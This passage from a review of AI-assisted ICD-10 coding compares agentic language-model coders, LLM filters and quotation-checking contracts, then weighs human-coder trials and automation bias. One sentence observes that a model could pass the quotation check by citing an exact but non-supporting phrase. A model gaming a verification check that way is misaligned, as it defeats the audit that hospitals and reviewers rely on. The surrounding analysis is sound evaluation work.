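Newer systems give a language model access to the classification and let it work through a note much as a coder would. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, compared this approach with two others on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries:

- PLM-ICD, the classifier, which scores every code it saw in training.
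- A fixed workflow based on Code Like Humans, in which a language model always takes the same steps in the same order.
- Agents, which are language models that choose their own next step. They had nine tools for searching the index, reading a code's full entry, looking up the guidelines and submitting codes. They could not submit a code that no search had returned.

Most notes contain mainly common codes, so Yock and colleagues selected 150 notes to cover three levels of rarity. Rare codes occurred up to 100 times in the training data, uncommon ones 101 to 1,000 times, and common ones more often. A separate set of 153 notes tested codes for injuries and their external causes. These require several steps. For a broken wrist, a coder may need one code for the fracture, one for the fall that caused it and one for the place where it happened. These are the micro-averaged F1 scores, with Claude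 Opus 4.6 as the language model in both the workflow and the agent:

| System | All codes: rare | All codes: uncommon | All codes: common | Injuries and causes: rare | Injuries and causes: uncommon | Injuries and causes: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| Fixed workflow | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Agent | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |

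PLM-ICD was best on common codes and much worse on rare ones. The fixed workflow more than doubled PLM-ICD's score on rare codes but almost completely failed on injuries, because it could not go back and search for the codes that belong together. The agent did much better than the workflow on injuries. Yock and colleagues write that the agent also had the best score on uncommon injury codes, but PLM-ICD is slightly ahead in their figures. With so few cases, the difference is far too small to matter.

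A reviewer should therefore search the note for uncoded unusual diseases if the codes come from PLM-ICD, and check every injury for a missing cause or place code if they come from the workflow.

Between 66% and 86% of the injury codes that the agents missed, depending on the type, had never come up in any search. Codes for the place of an accident were a particular problem. The rules can require one even when the note doesn't mention the place, so a model that looks for matching words has nothing to match.

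The agents' wrong codes had a different cause. Of their false positives, 74% to 95% were codes they had verified, meaning the agents had opened the code's full entry in the classification. Opening the entry confirms that the code exists and shows its notes, but does not establish that the patient has the condition. An agent could look up pneumonia, find a valid entry and submit the code for the invented patient. An interface should label such a code "found in the classification" instead of "verified".

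A false positive may not be a real error, as one published example shows. The discharge diagnosis was "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". For an inpatient, coders code both alternatives as if confirmed, and the agent did so. It did not code the raised white cell count, which it treated as part of the inflammation. It also coded the patient's sleep apnoea, which counted as a false positive because the hospital had not coded it. Yock and colleagues consider the agent's choice defensible. Whether the code is correct depends on whether the apnoea affected her care, which a reviewer could check in the nursing notes.

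Yock and colleagues also gave two agents PLM-ICD's suggestions at the start. GPT-5.2 then found more rare codes, but Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer because it focused on checking the suggestions and searched less on its own. Human coders may react differently, but the result is one more reason to try reading the note before opening the list.

Newer models have replaced all the language models in this study and may do better. Scores also depend on the system's design. Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to zero on injuries in the fixed workflow and around 0.3 when run as an agent.

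### Language models that check suggestions

*KREL* uses a language model to check candidate codes against the note and some of the coding rules. The model receives the candidates with hints such as "code first the underlying kidney disease", and labels each one "supported", "possible" or "not supported". "Supported" means the note explicitly documents the condition, and "possible" means the condition is clinically plausible but less explicit in the note. Codes labelled "not supported" should be removed.

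The final list includes both the supported and the possible codes. This is risky because "possible" has another meaning in the coding rules. An inpatient coder may code pneumonia if the doctor writes "possible pneumonia" at discharge, but not if the only basis is the model's "possible" label. The interface should show whether each code is supported or possible, and a reviewer should treat "possible" as a reason to look for the doctor's own statement.

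The check still helps: without it, precision on the MDACE summaries fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The rule hints raised average F1 only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51, because just 30 of the 541 correct codes depended on such rules. The system found 20 of those 30, while Code Like Humans found three. But the hints cover only paired and combined codes, and the rules on old or uncertain conditions are harder to express as links between codes.

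Akkhawatthanakun, Narupiyakul and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Agentic AI to Automate ICD-10 Medical Coding*, tried a simpler combination on 19,801 MIMIC-IV summaries. PLM-ICD proposed 15 codes for each note, and a language model removed those that it considered unsupported. The numbers of right and wrong codes below follow from the precision and the average length of the list:

| System | Codes per note | Precision | Right codes | Wrong codes |
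|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD alone | 15.0 | 55.8% | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| With Qwen2.5-3B | 2.0 | 37.0% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| With Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 55.1% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| With Phi-4-mini | 7.0 | 45.5% | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.9 | 52.6% | 4.2 | 3.7 |

The Llama filter removed 73% of the wrong suggestions, the figure Akkhawatthanakun and colleagues emphasise, but also about 74% of the right ones. Choosing four of the 15 codes at random would have given about the same precision, and choosing the four with the highest scores would probably have done better. None of the filters raised precision overall, though they helped on very short notes, where a fixed list of 15 contains far too many codes.

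The study did not measure recall, on the assumption that coders add missing codes during normal review. For each note, the Llama filter removed six correct codes that PLM-ICD had found, and coders would have to add them back. A hospital that uses such a filter should let reviewers see the codes it removed.

### Requiring a quotation

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, separate the checks that need language from those that do not. Their "contract" is a fixed procedure for deciding whether a medical record supports the items on a bill:

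1. A program finds the edition of the fee catalogue that applied on the treatment date. It checks that each item exists, does not exceed its maximum quantity and does not conflict with another item.
2. A language model reads the record and judges each item as supported, contradicted or missing required information. For the first two verdicts it must quote the record.
3. The program searches for the quotation. If it does not occur word for word, the program discards the verdict and marks the decision as incomplete.
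4. The program combines the results. It approves the bill only if every item has support and passes the rule checks.

The three verdicts would correspond to what a coder does with ICD codes. The note supports a code for heart failure and contradicts one for pneumonia with the words "Pneumonia ruled out." If someone proposed a code for kidney failure, the note would lack the required diagnosis from the doctor, and the coder would send the doctor a question.

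The evidence so far is limited. Hölter and colleagues used a made-up catalogue of 14 items, modelled on the German fee schedule, and 36 short cases. A language model drafted the cases and two of the researchers revised them. Four models ran the full procedure, and then handled each case in a single request without the separate checks:

| Model | Right outcomes with the contract | Right outcomes with one request | Wrong approvals with the contract | Wrong approvals with one request |
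|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The contract improved the results of two models and worsened those of the other two. Across all four, it reduced correct outcomes from 118 to 111 out of 144, but also reduced wrong approvals from 16 to 6, mostly because of MedGemma. A hospital that is more concerned about unjustified bills than extra work might accept this tradeoff.

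The extra work comes partly from the quotation rule. Across two versions of the contract, the program discarded 21 verdicts because they lacked a valid quotation, and 19 of them were correct. In one case, the record stated that no examination had taken place. Gemma correctly judged that the record contradicted the claimed examination but supplied no quotation, so the program recorded the case as impossible to evaluate, and a person would have to look at it again.

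Telling the models exactly what the record must contain helped more clearly. Gemma recognised 13 of 14 items with missing information when it was given these requirements, up from seven without them, and the other three models also improved. For ICD codes, the list of requirements for acute kidney failure could begin with "a diagnosis by the provider".

A quotation can match the note exactly and still not support the code, so a model could pass the check by citing "Pneumonia suspected on admission" for code 486. The contract also covers only the codes on the bill. If the hospital billed only for heart failure in the invented patient's case, every check would pass and none would flag the creatinine.

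## What trials with human coders found

Suggestions, highlighted words and rule checks are worth having only if people code better with them. Several studies have compared coders' speed, accuracy and satisfaction with and without such help. These do not always improve together. For example, a coder who accepts every suggestion without reading the note works quickly but also accepts the model's mistakes.

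### Who took part and what they saw

Chomutare and colleagues tested Easy-ICD, the Norwegian tool that offers five to seven codes, in a web-based trial with 15 coders from Norway and Sweden. Each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries from a gastrointestinal department, first ten longer ones (307 words on average) and then ten shorter ones (166 words). The trial used a crossover design in which one group had suggestions only for the longer notes and the other only for the shorter notes. *Improving Quality of ICD-10 Coding Using AI* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), the trial's protocol, describes a screen with the note, the suggestions, a colour-coded display to explain them, and a search function for other codes.

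The largest trial took place during routine work at a university hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,688 summaries that ten certified coders processed over 13 weeks in late 2024. An eleventh coder, close to retirement, did not want to use the AI interface and withdrew. Every week, the coders switched between manual coding and one of three models: HAN, an attention-based classifier; PubMedGPT-2, a small language model; and BioMistral, a larger one trained on medical text. They knew whether they had AI help, but not which model provided it.

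*Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the Kaohsiung screen. That version showed the record next to a checklist of suggested codes with their descriptions and confidence scores. Coders could search for missing codes and press a button to highlight key terms. In the trial, highlighting was a feature of HAN.

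*Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller before-and-after test at another Taiwanese hospital. Eight coders worked in pairs. Each pair coded ten notes by hand and later coded five other notes with a model's predicted codes. The system can also highlight words, but in this test the coders received only the codes.

*Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in China in which nine coders were given the same ten records. Each coder used only one of three methods: manual coding, code suggestions alone, or the full tool, CliniCoCo, which adds a heatmap of important words, similar past records, and a slider for the score threshold.

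### Speed

On the longer notes, coders with Easy-ICD were much faster. These are the median times per note:

| Group | Longer notes | Shorter notes |
|---|---|---|
| First group (9 coders) | 270 seconds, by hand | 119 seconds, with Easy-ICD |
| Second group (6 coders) | 121.5 seconds, with Easy-ICD | 101.5 seconds, by hand |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 123 seconds on a longer note, or 46% of the median time for manual coding. On the shorter notes, coders with the tool took about 11 seconds longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

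The groups differed, however. Six of the nine coders in the first group were Norwegian and had to read the notes in Swedish, while five of the six in the second group were Swedish. The second group was also faster on the shorter notes, where it had no help. If the second group was generally faster, the 46% is too high.

A rough correction for the difference between the groups is possible if the tool changes coding time by the same factor on all notes. The second group's time was 0.45 of the first group's on the longer notes, where the second group had the tool, and 0.85 on the shorter notes, where the first group had it. Dividing the first ratio by the second cancels out the difference between the groups and leaves the square of the tool's effect. The factor is therefore √(0.45/0.85), or 0.73, a saving of 27%. The tool may help more on longer notes, in which case this correction is too severe.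 Even the longer notes were short compared with the typical 1,400 words in MIMIC-III.

The trial's statistical test also treated the 300 coded notes as independent, although they came from only 15 people. This makes the time saving look more certain than it is.

Coders in Kaohsiung worked faster with each of the three models than by hand. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time per summary, followed by BioMistral and HAN. Dai and colleagues call the reduction substantial but give no percentage in the text.

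HAN's time saving is surprising, because only about a third of its suggestions on the trial's summaries were correct and it found just 17% of the correct codes. Part of the saving may come from the timing of the trial, because coders used AI for 37% of their summaries in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. If each month had the same number of summaries, 68% of the manual ones were from October, compared with 18% of the AI-assisted ones. Anything that made coding faster over those months, such as practice or easier cases, would therefore look like an effect of AI. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week. A national change of ICD-10 version also ended the trial before the coders had completed the planned rotation.

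The two smaller studies disagree. In the 2021 test, the median time was 5 minutes 39 seconds by hand and 5 minutes 43 seconds with the predicted codes. The coders said a case normally takes them 20 to 40 minutes, so the test cases were probably easy and left little time to save. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their system shortens coding to 30 seconds per case, but that figure covers only the model's prediction time and excludes human review.

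In the Chinese study, coders given suggestions took 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30 to 40% less than those coding by hand. Coders using the full CliniCoCo tool were slightly slower than those given only suggestions, probably because they spent time using its extra functions.

How suggestions save time also matters. They can harmlessly spare a coder from looking up codes, but they can also lead her to stop reading the note once the list looks complete. For the invented patient, stopping early would save her a minute but cause her to miss the creatinine result.

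### Accuracy

Coders were more accurate with Easy-ICD on both kinds of notes, but neither difference was statistically significant. They got 62% of the longer notes right by hand and 67% with the tool. On the shorter notes, the figures were 60% and 70%. The trial was too small to show whether the tool improves accuracy. On the longer notes, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 20.

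The reference codes came mainly from one senior Swedish coder, who could discuss difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague. The tool covered only 415 codes, all for digestive diseases, so the coders' task was easier than usual. Even with its help, they got nearly a third of the notes wrong. Chomutare and colleagues do not report whether the coders had accepted a wrong suggestion or overlooked a right one.

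Dai and colleagues write that the Kaohsiung coders maintained their accuracy, but do not report the coders' accuracy with and without AI. They compare the models' suggestions with the codes in the trial's records, which measures the models' accuracy rather than the coders'. The coders appear to have assigned those codes, often after seeing the suggestions, so any wrong suggestion a coder accepted would have counted as correct. Only a blind recoding of a sample could show whether the coders remained accurate.

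The 2021 test found the clearest improvement. The coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, a statistically significant increase. The weakest coder improved most, from 0.652 to 0.892. Two of the eight got slightly worse, including the best coder, who fell from 0.980 to 0.951. But all eight coded by hand first and used the predictions later, on different notes. Easier notes in the second part would have produced the same pattern, and with only five notes per pair, the notes could have been easier by chance. The reference codes again came from a single coder, the most experienced in the department.

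The model alone had an F1 of 0.715 on notes from the hospital where it was trained. If it did about as well on the test notes, the coders must have corrected many of its mistakes to reach 0.922. Chen and colleagues do not report the model's score on those notes, so this is only indirect evidence.

In the Chinese study, coders had higher precision and recall with bare suggestions than by hand, and higher still with CliniCoCo. Senior coders working by hand had an F1 of 0.72, and different senior coders using CliniCoCo had an F1 of more than 0.93. Nine coders were divided among the three versions, so one unusually good or bad coder could account for much of any difference between them.

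Gao and colleagues also found that coders using CliniCoCo were about three times as successful as manual coders at adding diagnoses missing from the doctor's list. This is encouraging because it shows that the tool can draw attention to the doctor's omissions, but it does not show that coders notice diagnoses the tool itself misses.

### Satisfaction and highlighted terms

Users mostly liked the tools. Coders gave Easy-ICD's suggestions an average of 4 out of 5 stars on the longer notes and 3.7 on the shorter ones, but they rated the suggestions for only 55 of the 150 notes that had them. Five of the eight coders in the 2021 test were willing to use the system at work.

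The Kaohsiung trial has far more data on satisfaction, with 1,947 survey responses. The software asked for a rating at random moments, so coders did not have to remember how they had felt weeks earlier. Satisfaction was highest with BioMistral and lowest with HAN, the model that highlighted key terms:

| Model | Highlighted terms | F1 on the trial's summaries | Time saved | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
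| HAN | Yes | 0.22 | Least | Lowest |
| PubMedGPT-2 | No | 0.53 | Most | Middle |
| BioMistral | No | 0.75 | Middle | Highest |

This trial doesn't show whether coders dislike highlighting, because HAN, the model that highlighted words, also made by far the worst suggestions. Highlights can hardly make up for a list that is mostly wrong. They may have annoyed coders, made no difference, or even made a poor model more tolerable. The hospital could have separated the two effects by showing HAN's highlights for a random half of the summaries and hiding them for the rest, or by adding highlights to BioMistral's suggestions.

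Coders were less satisfied with PubMedGPT-2 than with BioMistral, although PubMedGPT-2 saved them more time. They may have cared more about the quality of a model's suggestions than about speed.

Dai and colleagues expected less experienced coders to like the tools more, but those with under ten years' experience were less satisfied than the most senior ones. The less experienced coders may have found it harder to judge whether a suggestion was right. But with only ten coders, one or two people could have produced this result. The coder who withdrew did not complete the survey, so the most sceptical opinion is missing.

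### Learning from coders' corrections

Apart from CliniCoCo, the systems in these studies did not learn from the coders during the test. CliniCoCo is designed to use their corrections at three stages:

1. **Annotation.** A program turns the doctors' lists of diagnoses into provisional codes. Coders correct a small batch of records, and the program then selects more records with codes that still have too few corrected examples.
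2. **Training and prediction.** The model learns first from records without a list of diagnoses, then from the provisional codes, and finally from the corrected ones. For a new record, it also finds the three most similar corrected records and includes their codes in its score.
3. **Review.** The coder sees the suggestions with the heatmap, the similar records and the threshold slider.

Selecting records by their codes raised F1 by about one to three points for the less common groups of diseases and made little difference for the common ones. Gao and colleagues also tested how much correction is worthwhile when 30% of the diagnoses on the doctors' lists are vague, wrong or missing. With 1,500 corrected records, the model's F1 was 0.829, and another 1,500 added only 0.014. They simulated the corrections with reference codes, so these results don't account for mistakes that human coders would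 make.

In the second stage, past decisions directly affect new suggestions. The final score is 0.7 times the model's own score plus 0.3 times the score from the similar records. Suppose the three records most similar to the invented patient's have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second has a pneumonia code. The score for pneumonia falls from 0.71 to 0.59 (0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.3). If none of the three had the code, the score would be just under 0.50, and pneumonia would drop off the list.

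Coders could also give feedback while they work on a note. *Enhancing Clinical Coding through Interactive Machine Learning* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that suggests one code at a time and uses the coder's response to choose the next. This suits rules that link codes. For example, once a coder has accepted codes for hypertension and heart failure, the model could suggest the code that combines them. Gan and colleagues also hope the model will adapt to a hospital's preferences without complete retraining.

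Gan and colleagues' results are preliminary. After brief training on a fifth of the MIMIC-III training data, their model needed an average of 1,792 suggestions to find every correct code for a note. PLM-ICD needed 3,413 after the same training, but only 325 when fully trained. No coder would review hundreds of suggestions for one note, so a usable version would have to stop much earlier and miss some codes. Gan and colleagues planned a study with coders but had not yet run it.

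### When accepted errors become training data

Chen and colleagues also planned to retrain their model automatically on data from its users. If a coder accepted a wrong suggestion, it could then become a training example. In the CliniCoCo calculation, one accepted error would make another more likely. Suppose the coder of the most similar record had overlooked the words "ruled out" and accepted a pneumonia code. The score from the similar records would rise from 0.3 to 0.8, and the invented patient's score for pneumonia would be 0.74 instead of 0.59.

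Accepted errors also make the model look more precise than it is when its suggestions are measured against the final codes, and the effect grows as reviewers check less carefully. Suppose 700 of 1,000 suggestions are right, and reviewers accept all of these and reject 210 of the 300 wrong ones. The other 90 enter the record, so the model's measured precision is 0.79, although its true precision is 0.70.

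Omissions have a similar effect. If the model doesn't suggest kidney failure and the reviewer doesn't notice the high creatinine level, the record becomes an example of a patient without a kidney diagnosis.

Gao and colleagues found that F1 fell as they added more random errors to the doctors' lists. The same number of accepted errors could do more harm, because a model can partly average out random errors, but accepted errors repeat and reinforce its own mistakes.

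A hospital can still use its coders' decisions to train the model if it records more than the final list of codes. The software should record which codes a coder actively checked and which she left as they were, and the hospital should give the unchecked ones little or no weight in training. It should also ask coders for a reason for each override. A coder may reject hypertension because the doctor didn't document it or because the code doesn't affect payment, and only the first reason should affect what the model learns about the note. The hospital again needs a blindly coded sample to test each new version of the model.

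### Explanations and wrong suggestions

The trials make it plausible that suggestions save time on longer notes and help some coders find more of the correct codes. The size of either benefit is uncertain, and no study convincingly showed both.

None of the studies randomly assigned coders to see the same suggestions with or without an explanation. The Chinese study came closest, by comparing bare suggestions with the full CliniCoCo tool. But the full tool added the heatmap, similar records and slider together, and the bare version also lacked the improvements from coders' corrections. Gao and colleagues also do not say whether they assigned coders at random. The better results with CliniCoCo could therefore be due to any of its functions, better suggestions, or better coders.

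The studies also did not report how many wrong suggestions coders caught. The Easy-ICD protocol included a plan to examine how often coders adopted them, and the software logged the necessary data, but the published trial omits this analysis.

Without that number, nobody can calculate how much a review is worth. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated the review of PLM-ICD's codes for MIMIC-IV stays and had to assume how well the reviewers would do. Reviewing the 20% of stays with the greatest estimated financial risk raised F1 from 0.593 to 0.742 if reviewers corrected every error, and to 0.698 if they missed 30%. The simulated reviewers never changed a correct code to a wrong one, but real reviewers sometimes do. The interns who used CliniCoCo did worse than the model would have done alone.

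## Keeping reviewers from accepting wrong codes

Unlike the trials with coders, experiments in medical diagnosis have measured how often people follow wrong advice from a machine. Several found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. This bias leads to commission errors, such as when the reviewer accepts pneumonia for the invented patient because it is on the list, and omission errors, such as when she overlooks the creatinine because the list has no kidney code.

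Anchoring is a related bias, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. A reviewer who sees "pneumonia" on the screen before reading the note is more likely to take antibiotics in the note as confirmation.

### How often experts follow wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the readers rather than wrong ones misleading them.

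Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much lower rate. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with a model's estimate. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the model. In another 29, an expert corrected a wrong estimate after seeing a right one. The model therefore caused slightly more errors than it corrected at the 25% threshold, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

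The 7% probably understates the risk, because the 560 assessments include those where the model was right or the expert had already been wrong. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without the model.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of about 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the model's, so an expert who first said 20% and then saw the model's estimate of 40% would end up near 29%, on the other side of the threshold. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, the weight they gave the model's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Time pressure didn't make them switch to wrong answers more often, but the wrong answers they switched to were further from the truth.

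These weights don't carry over to coding, because a coder can't choose a point halfway between two codes. The effect of time pressure may carry over, though a backlog of records is a different kind of pressure from a ten-second countdown.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) covers the task closest to coding, in which 18 clinicians marked medical concepts in clinical text and matched them to standard labels. The clinicians generally learned when to rely on the software's suggestions. But when the software had filled in the annotations beforehand, they accepted improper ones and added fewer of their own. Showing coders a list of codes as soon as they open a note could easily have both effects.

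Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by a model. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and 9.6 points among students. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the model. A hospital should therefore expect new coders to need the most protection.

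### Whether explanations help

An explanation can expose a bad reason for a suggestion, but it can also make a wrong suggestion more convincing. Researchers have mostly measured how clinicians feel about explanations. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 33 studies measured trust, and 24 of them reported a positive effect. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found a benefit, two found harm, and two found mixed results or no effect.

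In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a large 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan. The team asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. A biased model might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the predictions were based on.

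| Model | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Reasonably accurate | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. This gain was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

Some of the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have warned the clinicians. If a model assigns the code for an acute clot because of the words "ankle swelling", highlighting those words should warn a coder in the same way, but this trial gives a reason to doubt that it will. The comparison isn't exact, because a coder can read the highlighted words and only has to check what the doctor documented, which is easier than interpreting an X-ray. Training might also help,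 since two thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased against some groups of patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

Written explanations may be riskier than heat maps. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared the two in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the model was right about ten. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw its advice:

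| What they saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation raised accuracy the most when the model was right and lowered it the most when the model was wrong. Because the model was usually right, the explanation also had the best average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the format that made people most likely to accept wrong advice.

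The example images also made wrong advice more persuasive, though less than the text did. The images always had the same label as the prediction, so they could only support it. Exemplar auditing also retrieves cases where the model was wrong, which might reduce this problem, but Xu and colleagues did not test that.

Xu and colleagues suggest that fluent text is persuasive because it is easy to follow. Readers have to interpret a heat map or compare a similar image, but a paragraph gives them a finished argument. Fluent text can also change how people see the evidence. The explanation for one harmless but irregular mole said that its two halves did not match, a typical sign of melanoma, and a reader unsure about the shape could then see the halves as mismatched. This is anchoring as well as automation bias. Similarly, a coder could read "abnormal X-ray treated with antibiotics, consistent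 with pneumonia" and stop looking for the doctor's conclusion.

The second experiment, with 153 primary care physicians, is weak evidence that experts resist bad advice. Wrong advice in any format hardly changed their accuracy at naming the skin disease in a photograph. But they had identified only 11.5% of the diseases without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would not have affected the result. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but its advantage over the written explanation (a gain of 25.8 points against 17.7) could be due to chance.

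In radiology, a written explanation did better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a much older model than those now available. The share of wrong diagnoses that the radiologists followed depends on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong, so the table gives a range where there were both kinds:

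| Output | Gain over no help, in points | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Their advantage came mainly from following right diagnoses more often, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases instead of 75%). Adjusting for this did not remove the advantage. But the 30% comes from only four cases, and the formats did not differ significantly on the cases where GPT-4 was either right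 in every format or wrong in every format.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians used a language model to help diagnose blood diseases from admission notes. Less experienced physicians improved, but they improved much less when the model's answers were biased, and step-by-step reasoning did not restore the improvement. Admission notes are closer than X-rays to the material coders work with, although the physicians were making diagnoses, not checking documentation.

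On this evidence, a hospital can't assume that explanations will help its coders catch more wrong codes. It has to change how they review codes and measure whether that helps.

### A review procedure

The following steps address the problems in these experiments, though none of the experiments tested the whole procedure:

1. The reviewer reads the note and lists the conditions to code before she sees any suggestions.
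2. She compares her list with the model's and sees the evidence for and against each code.
3. She gives a reason for each decision, including when she accepts a code.
4. She sends doubtful cases to a second reviewer, who decides without seeing the first decision.

A reviewer can judge the note before seeing the model's codes. For the invented patient, she might write "heart failure, old clot, high creatinine, pneumonia ruled out". The model's pneumonia suggestion would then contradict something she had already written. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order by showing people a model's advice either before or after they made their own diagnosis. They counted people as deferential if they were right only on images where the model was also right. Showing the advice first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points when the advice came with a written explanation.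 Among lay people, the average rise was about eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for letting the human go first, but final accuracy was about the same in either order. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions helped doctors more if they saw them before forming their own hypotheses. Reading the note first is easier to justify as a way to find missing codes. Zewe describes a similar idea, in which users commit to a diagnosis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

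The main drawback is that a typical MIMIC-III summary takes about six minutes to read, so a hospital might require this step only for selected stays.

Reviewers should see passages from the note that count against a code, such as "Pneumonia ruled out", rather than a longer list of possible codes. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong one, and Spitzer and colleagues suspect that such a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. We don't yet know whether contrary passages help, because none of these experiments tested them separately. If a reviewer takes five seconds to read the main contrary passage for each code, a note with 15 codes will take another 75 seconds to review.

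**Giving reasons.** If the software asks for a reason only when the reviewer overrides a suggestion, accepting is always quicker. Asking for a reason in both cases removes that incentive. This step rests on common sense rather than an experiment, and reviewers may learn to click the first reason on a menu. Selecting the passage that justifies the code would be harder to do without thinking. At five seconds per code, this again takes 75 seconds per note, more than half of the two minutes that the Norwegian tool saved on longer notes. The hospital could require it only for the main diagnosis, codes that affect payment, and codes that were not on the reviewer's own list.

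**Asking a second reviewer.** In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. The researchers simulated this with over 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the model's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. In 16 comparisons with advice that came with an explanation, it did clearly better in 11 and worse in three. Those three all involved a task where people alone did little better than guessing.

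However, when the model was wrong, which is the case that matters most here, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people the model's advice. People who initially disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker rejected the model's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people and models tend to find the same cases difficult. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the models were right in 77% of cases, and tiebreakers confirmed those right answers much more often than advised people adopted them.

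This procedure also takes a lot of labor. In the simulation, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, and a note has many codes. Even if the reviewer and the model disagreed on only 22% of codes, and disagreements on different codes were independent, 98% of notes with 15 codes would have at least one disagreement, so a second coder would have to read nearly every note.

A hospital should therefore choose which disagreements to send on. Good candidates are those over codes that affect payment, and those over codes the reviewer accepted despite contrary evidence or even though she had left them off her own list. Questions about unclear documentation, such as the creatinine without a diagnosis, should still go to the doctor.

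### Measuring the review with planted errors

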